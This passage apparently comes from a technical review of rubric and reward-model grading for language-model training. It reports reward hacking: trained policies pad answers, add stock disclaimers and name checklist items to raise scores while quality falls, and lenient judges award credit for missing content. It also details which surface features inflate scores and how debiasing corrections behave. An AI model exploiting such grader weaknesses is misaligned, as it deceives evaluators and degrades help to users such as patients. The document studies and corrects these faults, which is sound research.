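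The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric judging in general has limits. But one model wrote all the descriptions and was told to leave out the subject matter, which may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

### Do other audits find the same judge errors?

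In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench prompts throughout training. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were too lenient. The opposite error, rejecting a criterion that the stronger judge accepted, occurred in at most 3.1% of cases. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Several of the authors work at Scale AI, and they used the same weak judge and rubric collection, so this is more a repetition than an independent check.

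Fan and Yoon, at Nanyang Technological University, provide a more independent audit. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's own criteria, and the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. The same thing happened when the newer GPT-5.4-mini was the training judge. The problem therefore isn't specific to machine-written rubrics or to GPT-4o-mini.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers evidence from another family of models. A Doubao model was the judge during training, and a second Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results. Before training, the Doubao grader marked 27.5% of the physician-written criteria as met when DeepSeek marked them as unmet. After training, that share rose to 44–46%, although the policy had never trained on those criteria.

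However, the judge with the fewest errors does not always produce the best model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a range of judges and scored the trained models with three frontier models. On HealthBench, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models better than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 37%, compared with 46% for Grok's. The inexpensive Gemma 4 26B produced a policy that scored 45%. Very weak judges could still do harm, and one left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting score. One plausible reason for the mismatch between agreement and training results is that agreement on a fixed set of answers counts every error equally, whereas training can amplify any error the policy learns to repeat.

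### What the rubrics reward

To look for rubric faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric items for 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence-based items carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based items 8.6%, and uncategorized items 1.1%. On HealthBench, presence-based items carried 76.1% and absence-based items 22.5%. The table also shows how often the policy met each type of item before and after training with the strong judge.

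| Category, with an example | RubricHub weight | Met before | Met after | HealthBench weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention: discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 4.7% |
| List of items: names at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 12.6% |
| Specific claim: states why blood thins in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer: advises consulting a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
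| Style: uses clear language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness: contains no medical errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Constraint: invents no eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **22.5%** |

Disclaimers gained the most, almost 35 points, compared with under 13 for specific claims. Among the absence-based items, the policy met slightly more of the correctness items but broke more of the constraints, which produced a small overall decline.

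*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of Google's AI-written summaries for medical searches, provides a rough check on the HealthBench figure. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria it used, 70% describe content to show and 30% describe content to avoid. This split counts criteria without weighting them, so the two results need not match exactly, but in both, most of the emphasis is on content to include.

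Not all presence-based criteria reward surface features. Nearly half of RubricHub's weight is on specific claims, and some of these will be key reasoning steps, like the 9% result in the test question. Topic mentions, disclaimers and style together carry 23% of the weight in RubricHub and 32% in HealthBench. By that narrower measure, HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put more weight on surface features, though they balance inclusion and avoidance better.

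### The preference reversal

The strongest evidence of a rubric fault comes from the strong-judge medical run. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither method produced a tie in 432 of the 500 comparisons, and in 304 of those the panel favored the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. Errors by the training judge can't explain this result, because the panel applied the rubric itself.

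The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last two columns give the changes on HealthBench prompts and in a replication from *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Dimension | Before | After | Change | Change, HealthBench | Change, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
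| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |

The reversal was smaller on HealthBench, where the untrained model won 57% of the decided comparisons judged by the rubric-free panel. In science, the strong-judge model won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against its untrained version.

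Ryu and colleagues, at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, used the same policy and rubric collection with another training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The share of presence-based criteria met rose by 15.0 points and the share of absence-based criteria met fell by 3.2 points, nearly the same as in the original result. The trained model won only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons in medicine and 38.6% in science. Its medical answers grew from about 2,400 characters to 9,200. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then answered again several times at greater length.

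How bad the trained answers look to judges without a rubric depends partly on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told judges to base the factual score on the number of false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The answers in the audit nearly tripled in length. Across checkpoints, answers to the same prompt that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). A longer answer can therefore lose points for accuracy even if its claims are as reliable as before. A patient who acts on one of the extra false claims is still worse off, but the lower score alone doesn't show that the model knows less.

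Ryu and colleagues' results illustrate how much the instructions can matter. A model trained on one of their modified rewards beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the original instructions and on 88.6% under another set. They did not include the model trained on the standard reward in the second test, so its 3.1% win rate was measured only under the original instructions.

### Where the reversal holds

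The reversal also depends on the domain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared trained and untrained models in four domains. The figures are the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
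| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. In science they disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's science answers, even though it rated nearly all of them repetitive or padded when asked separately. It apparently gave more weight to their extra completeness than to their length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

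*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides evidence from medicine that doesn't rely on an overall preference. On physician-written criteria kept out of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. One held-out criterion is that an emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

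*RubricArmor* (2026) reports better results on general chat. With every rubric-writing method tested, three small models trained on rubrics for 2,000 user requests beat their original versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares whole answers. For one model, the method with the highest raw win rate lost its lead once scoring controlled for length and style, so part of its advantage came from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

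### What the correlations leave open

The audit doesn't show that the distribution of weight caused the decline in quality. During training, answers became longer, made more claims and met more presence-based criteria at the same time. A reward that favored length for some other reason could produce the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and propose reweighting the categories as a next experiment. They trained only once per configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

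The reversal was milder on HealthBench, but the model had trained on RubricHub in both cases, and only the test prompts and rubrics differed. The result therefore doesn't show that training on a better-balanced rubric does less damage. Testing that would require training one model on each kind of rubric.

The cause is also disputed. Mahmoud and colleagues blame criteria missing from the rubric, such as penalties for padding and falsehood. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up scores for individual criteria, because changing only how the grader combines them recovered part of the loss in medicine. The two explanations are compatible, since a longer answer can earn more reward either because a penalty is missing or because the sum lets easy points replace hard ones.

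### How to audit a rubric

An auditor first classifies each item by what an answer must do to benefit from it. The sign of the weight is a poor guide, as the neck-pain rubric showed. One of the prompts that Li and colleagues used to generate RubricHub criteria calls for only negative weights. But the items that penalize omissions, such as missing components or safety notes, are presence-based.

If a language model does the classifying, a person should check a sample of its labels. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), several models classified HealthBench criteria under a different scheme and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

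The next step is to add up the absolute weights by type, with a separate total for the points an answer can earn without the key reasoning step. In the rubric for the test question, all 12 points are presence-based, but it is more useful to know that an answer can earn 7 of them without using the prevalence. The auditor also has to read the prompt and list the requirements that no item covers, because adding up existing weights can't reveal missing criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats missing criteria as a fault in their own right.

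If a trained model is available, the auditor then collects its answers and the untrained model's answers to the same held-out prompts. A judge from a different model family than the training judge should grade both sets. If *s<sub>T</sub>* is the share of weight on items of type *T* and Δ*m<sub>T</sub>* is the change in the weighted share of those items that the answers meet, the change in the rubric score is approximately

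$$\Delta R \approx \sum_T s_T\,\Delta m_T$$

In the strong-judge medical run, the presence-based items contribute 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points, almost the entire gain of 13.5. Disclaimers alone contribute 0.084 × 34.9 = 2.9 points, which is more than a fifth of the gain, though they carry about a twelfth of the weight.

Finally, judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric, seeing each pair in both orders and under more than one set of instructions. If they prefer the untrained model's answers even though the training score has risen, the auditor can have a stronger judge regrade both sets with the same rubric. The gain probably came from the original judge's errors if it disappears on regrading, and from a flaw in the rubric if it remains.

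## Tests that edit an answer and watch the grade

In the trained models' answers, length, the number of claims and the number of criteria met all rose together, so the audits could not isolate the property that raised the score. An edit test can. The tester takes an existing answer, changes one feature, keeps everything else as close to the original as possible, and has the grader score both versions. For *n* answers *y<sub>i</sub>* to prompts *x<sub>i</sub>*, with edited versions *y′<sub>i</sub>*, the effect of the feature is the average change in reward:

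$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i,y_i')-R(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

If the grader uses a rubric, the tester can use its weights to predict how much an edit should change the reward. In the test question, adding headings to the terse answer should raise its reward by 1/12, or about 8 points out of 100, and deleting its calculation should lower it by 5/12, or about 42 points. If the measured change is different, either the judge made errors or the edit altered more than the tester intended. A learned reward model has no stated weights, so editing answers is one of the few ways to find out what raises its score.

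Changing only one feature of an answer is harder than grading the result. A language model usually makes the edit, and it may change the tone of the whole answer while adding a list or removing a sentence. A good test therefore includes a control edit that shouldn't affect the score, such as a paraphrase.

### What a medical rubric rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained policies do, and scored them with the usual weighted sum. The table gives the average change in score on a 100-point scale.

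| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase (control) | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Rewriting alone changes the reward by about a point, so only the first edit has a clearly larger effect (interval 5.9 to 8.7). A concrete term earns points even when it goes unused, but a general mention of the topic doesn't. The needless test loses no points because no criterion forbids it.

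The last row is the most worrying. One of the training rubrics, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, including one worth 10 points for listing urgent warning signs. Losing that criterion would lower the reward by about 4 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 on average, or by 2 if one assumes that the rewriting itself added a point, so most deletions must have had little or no effect. Perhaps another sentence in the answer met the same criterion, no criterion covered the advice, or the judge still gave credit for the missing advice. If the two effects add up, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item scores about 6 points higher. Naming an item did not raise the reward when the same criteria counted only in groups that had to be met together, as in the protocol-level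 rubrics that the paper proposes.

The same test gave different results in other domains. The second edit in this table adds correct, relevant material that no criterion covers. The last column shows how a policy's score changed after training on each rubric. The score measures how well its answers address the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid padding and separate supported claims from uncertain ones.

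| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Naming edits with no effect | Answer quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 | −11.2 |

Naming doesn't raise the reward in science, where a typical criterion requires a derivation. Unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, presumably because some of it happened to address a criterion. It also made the answers more repetitive or padded, and the share that passed a redundancy check fell by 25 to 38 percentage points. Moving the new material from the end of the answer into the body made little difference to the reward. In medicine, appended material earned 41.4 points and integrated material 40.3, though only 35 cases allowed a fair comparison.

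The edits only partly predicted the damage from training. Medicine, where both edits raised the reward most, had the largest loss. But added material raised the reward slightly more in writing than in dialogue, and the writing answers improved, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain. An edit test shows what the reward encourages, but whether more of it is harmful depends on the task.

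A developer can also test a single criterion this way before adding it to a rubric. The same paper tested one that requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the original answers and 56.3% of the paraphrases. Adding rubric terms raised the figure to 81.7%, and inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation raised it to 80.5%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore penalizes unnecessary additions but barely penalizes the loss of the most important advice.

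### Credit for content that is missing

In the deletion test by Fan and Yoon, judges usually still gave credit after the required content was deleted. Compared with deleting generic statements, deleting the required content lowered the share of awards kept by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 made the edits, and if it left any of the required content in place, the judges would look more lenient than they are.

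They call this error Vacuous Credit. The judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the answer has none of the information or action that the criterion requires. The judge may be crediting an empty assurance, generic safety advice or a defensive qualification. A high score for an answer that gives two of three required examples isn't Vacuous Credit, because some of the required content is there. The category is therefore narrower than the judge errors in the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the largest group consisted of partly met criteria.

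To measure how much of an answer's reward is vacuous, let *m<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the judge credits criterion *k*, let *e<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the required content is completely absent, and let *P* be the total available points. Then

$$v=\frac1P\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,e_k$$

where the sum covers only criteria that ask for specific information or an action. Subtracting *v* from the reward removes the false credit and leaves the rest unchanged.

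One such award can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose an answer to the test question defines sensitivity, uses headings and adds that test results need careful interpretation. It deserves 3 points out of 12, but gets 8 if the judge accepts the last remark as the key step. If the other answers in its group are two polished wrong ones at 7 and the terse correct one at 5, the group average is 6.75, so training makes this answer more probable. Without the false credit, it scores 3, below the new average of 5.5, and training makes it less probable. Fan and Yoon's training method limits the credit for each criterion by a separate score for whether the content is present.

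### Edits when the weights are hidden

With a learned reward model, the tester can only compare whole scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues varied five features of language model writing: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They rewrote each answer twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to remove it again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than the first with the original, so both versions carried traces of machine rewriting.

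The study used 100 pairs of answers per feature, and three people judged each pair. The skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version that exaggerates the feature higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority human choice. The study tested four reward models trained on the same preference collection and three general models used as judges.

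A model can have a large skew and still mostly agree with people. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of them, because people usually preferred the lists too. For length, the skew was only 60.1%, but there was considerably more disagreement. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The general models had a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

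Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A mild tendency in the data, or one that reflects something else about the answers, can therefore become a strong preference in the model.

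Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, studied other formatting features by sorting existing answer pairs. One reward model, FsfairX, picked the better answer 90.8% of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks than the other answer, and 71.1% when it had fewer. The figures were 93.2% and 75.6% for paragraph breaks, and 94.0% and 66.7% for bold text. The 66.7% seems to be based on very few pairs, since all three reward models scored exactly 66.67% or 100% there. Sorting is also weaker evidence than editing, because the two groups of pairs contain different questions.

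Newer reward models may be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model built on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. A developer who assumes that a reward model favors length could therefore correct it in the wrong direction.

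### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty. If *r* is the original score and |*y*| the number of characters, the corrected score is

$$r'(y)=r(y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

Shinoda and colleagues tested a length penalty with α = 0.001, which subtracts one point for every extra 1,000 characters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point penalty lowers an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. Another method can estimate the correction by regression. It fits a line or curve to score against length over a collection of answers, then subtracts the fitted part.

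They compared both with their own method, which edits the network itself. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt, and fixes each at its median value. These neurons make up less than 2% of the total. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard ones.

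| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons fixed at median | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Regression raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 30 points, lowered it on the easy pairs by 29, and left the overall result unchanged. It had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. A developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have judged it a great success. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off mainly by changing very little, although for a second reward model it raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 2 points and lowered it on the easy pairs by half a point.

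The trade-off also appeared in trained models. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label preference data and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 44.0% but lowered the raw win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. The neuron edit raised both rates by less than 2 points each.

The regression has another problem when the reward is used for GRPO. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, but a correlation between length and score over many prompts also reflects differences between prompts, since some need longer answers than others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) retested a published regression method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation over all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same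 prompt, however, the four newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. On mathematics problems, all five models tended to score longer answers higher.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested how penalizing length changes a policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest. Over the same range, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy,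 so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a correction for one feature redirects the policy to another feature that the reward model also favors. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if each answer's true quality is known. The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set and differ only in the policy's starting point. After training, the correction works cleanly in the first case. In the second it works but also shifts another feature, in the third it only shifts the problem, and in the fourth it overcorrects and lowers quality. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine answers from the optimized policy and measure features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with this evidence.

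### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also train the reward model on edited answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the losing answer to include it and kept its label as the loser. After this training, the average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

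The average combines changes in opposite directions. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not initially favored those last two features more than people did. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize it, which is wrong when people like the feature or are indifferent to it.

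Ties can teach indifference. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained on two kinds of synthetic pairs. For the first, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. A pair for the test question might contain the 9% answer and a copy that ignores the prevalence. For the second, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so a higher score for one of them can only come from features such as length or style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

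$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero. The method therefore needs no list of surface features, unlike the one that Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

The new method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly to 87.8%, from 81.2% with standard training and 82.5% with an earlier method that added synthetic pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model reached 85.5% with the new method, 79.1% with standard training and 83.5% with the earlier method, but on the difficult chat questions the new method did worse than the earlier one (65.8% against 69.2%). Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Under 21 of them, the direct-comparison model trained with the new method ranked answers more accurately than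 the one trained with the earlier method. Every version of the training that included ties produced a more robust model than training on the quality edits alone.

### Changing weights inside a learned reward model

Most learned reward models do have weights, though not for criteria that a person could read. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers *h*, and a final layer, the reward head, computes a weighted sum:

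$$r = w^{\top}h+b$$

Suppose that moving *h* in some direction *p*, scaled to length 1, corresponds to making an answer longer. The developer can remove that direction from *h*, or equivalently change the weights:

$$w' = w-\lambda\,(w^{\top}p)\,p$$

Setting λ = 1 removes the effect of movement along *p* on the score, and smaller values remove part of it. This is the closest equivalent to lowering a criterion's weight in a rubric.

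Fein and colleagues use edited answers to find the direction. They average *h* over padded answers and over concise answers to the same questions, and take the difference. Removing this direction narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise correct answers, both in the older model that favored length and in the newer ones that penalized it. When the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and score within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. General accuracy dropped slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method had less success with agreement, which overlaps with information the reward model needs. It couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

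*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several features at once. The method trains an encoder with a separate dimension for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, using controlled rewrites and natural differences between answers. Each attribute gets its own direction and correction strength λ. The method chooses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and corrects for the highest-ranked ones, without needing preference labels for the new data.

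Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.9 on a benchmark of judge biases. The better of two methods that retrain the reward model gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests. Results varied widely between models. On the style-conflict set, one model rose from 20.3% to 56.1% and another from 36.2% to 43.6%.

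The regression on length showed that pairs of this kind favor any correction that penalizes style, so policies trained with a corrected reward give more useful evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with an edited reward model, and an independent judge found less padding and sycophancy at similar quality. This partly meets what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, but the judge did not rate overconfidence, which the length penalty had made worse.

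### Hedging

Hedging needs separate treatment because some of it makes an answer better. Warranted uncertainty depends on the evidence and tells the reader something. In the test question, "about 9%, but higher if you already have symptoms" is warranted, and so is the 9% itself, which expresses much more doubt about the diagnosis than 90% does. A defensive qualification, such as "results may vary, so consult a professional", fits almost any answer and protects the writer more than it informs the reader. (Vagueness is different again. "Exercise supports health" is vague but contains no hedge.)

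Rubric graders tend to reward defensive qualifications. In the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues, training raised the share of criteria met more for safety disclaimers than for any other type of criterion. Some of those disclaimers were presumably appropriate, but a criterion that any warning satisfies doesn't separate them from unnecessary ones. Vacuous Credit adds a second route to reward, since a judge may accept a defensive qualification in place of the specific content that another criterion requires.

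Learned reward models mostly lean the other way. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct and incorrect answers to factual and mathematical questions. If *C* is a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one and *U* the expression of uncertainty, they argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four versions like this:

$$r(C)\ \ge\ r(C{+}U)\ \ge\ r(I{+}U)\ \ge\ r(I)$$

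All five reward models violated the last inequality, usually scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such a score rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

Removing the direction for hedging reduced this bias in all five models. Afterwards, each still scored the direct version higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and scored the hedged version higher where it didn't. But removing too much can destroy useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the label each reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to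 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. For that second model, half-strength removal left the correlation unchanged.

At least one result points in the opposite direction. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 of one reward model's preferences and kept those that held up in tests on edited answers. It identified six features that could be used to exploit the model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. A reward model might therefore penalize "I'm not sure" but favor "with roughly 80% confidence", which sounds precise even if nothing supports the number. The sample was small and covered a single model, but the result shows why a test of hedging should use more than one wording.

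Correcting for length can make overconfidence worse, because hedges add words and a length penalty discourages them. Lamparth and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the rise in confidence they observed.

The ranking of the four versions also depends on each question having a definite answer and the hedge adding no information. Where the evidence is unsettled, as in much of medicine, an answer that explains the uncertainty can be better than a direct one, and *C* + *U* should come first. To see whether a grader makes this distinction, a tester can add the same stock caveat to well-supported and poorly supported answers, then repeat the test with a caveat that names the missing evidence. If the stock caveat raises every score by the same amount, the grader is rewarding its presence. A rubric writer can reduce the problem by replacing "acknowledges uncertainty" with a criterion that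 a stock caveat doesn't meet, such as "says that the risk depends on how common the disease is in the patient's group".

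## Methods for setting criterion weights, compared on ranking tests

In a ranking test, only the weights change, while the answers, the criteria and the judge's verdicts stay fixed. The tester takes pairs of answers in which people or an objective check have already identified the better one, computes each answer's weighted sum, and counts how often the better answer scores higher. A tie usually earns half a point.

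Weights can change which of two answers ranks higher only when each answer meets a criterion that the other misses, like the terse and polished answers to the test question. If one answer meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, it wins under any positive weights. If both meet the same criteria, they tie. This limits how much better weights can help, and most gains over equal weights are a few percentage points.

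The broadest comparison is *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tests eight ways of setting weights against a uniform baseline that gives each of *K* criteria a weight of 1/*K*. Under uniform weights, the terse correct answer to the test question scores 1/5 and the polished wrong one 4/5.

### Numbers and labels from a language model

The simplest alternative is to ask a language model how much each criterion matters. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1 write each rubric and give every criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A criterion gets 3 if missing it would frustrate the user and 1 if the user wouldn't mind at all. The importance labels of Gunjal and colleagues work similarly, except that the developer decides what number each label stands for.

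On a narrow scale, the key step may not outweigh the minor items combined. If the key step gets a weight of 3 and the four minor items in the test question get 1 each, the polished answer still scores higher, by 4 points to 3.

The model also has to assign weights to all the criteria at once. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models give inconsistent numerical ratings and that, when they rate several attributes together, one rating influences the next. Developers can reduce this problem by averaging the weights from several runs or by asking for coarse labels instead of numbers.

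### Lower weights for correlated criteria

A developer can also derive weights from the verdicts, without asking anyone which criteria matter. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this as the last step of a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A language model drafts criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers, then splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet into narrower ones. Filters remove redundant criteria and those that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, which makes overlap between criteria more likely.

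The weights come from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the verdicts on each criterion vary and how closely they move with the verdicts on the others. Let μ<sub>k</sub> be the average margin by which criterion *k* favors the better answer. Shen and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the judge's errors, the probability of ranking a pair wrongly is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}\right)$$

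The best weights therefore depend on μ, which nobody can measure without labeled pairs. Shen and colleagues assume instead that, once the correlations are removed, every criterion carries the same amount of information. This gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. They call these whitened uniform weights, and the calculation needs only unlabeled answers.

In the earlier example of the university dean, teaching and administration have a 0.7 correlation, and publications are independent of both. If all three have equal spread, whitening changes their weights from one third each to 0.39 for publications and 0.30 for each of the others. By design, whitening only partly corrects for overlap, so three nearly identical criteria would together count about 1.7 times as much as one independent criterion, instead of three times.

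Σ doesn't measure how important each criterion is. If a rubric has separate criteria for mentioning the prevalence, using it and reaching 9%, whitening lowers the weights of all three, even though together they describe the key reasoning step. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend whitened weights when quality is spread over many criteria, and weights from a language model when one criterion clearly dominates.

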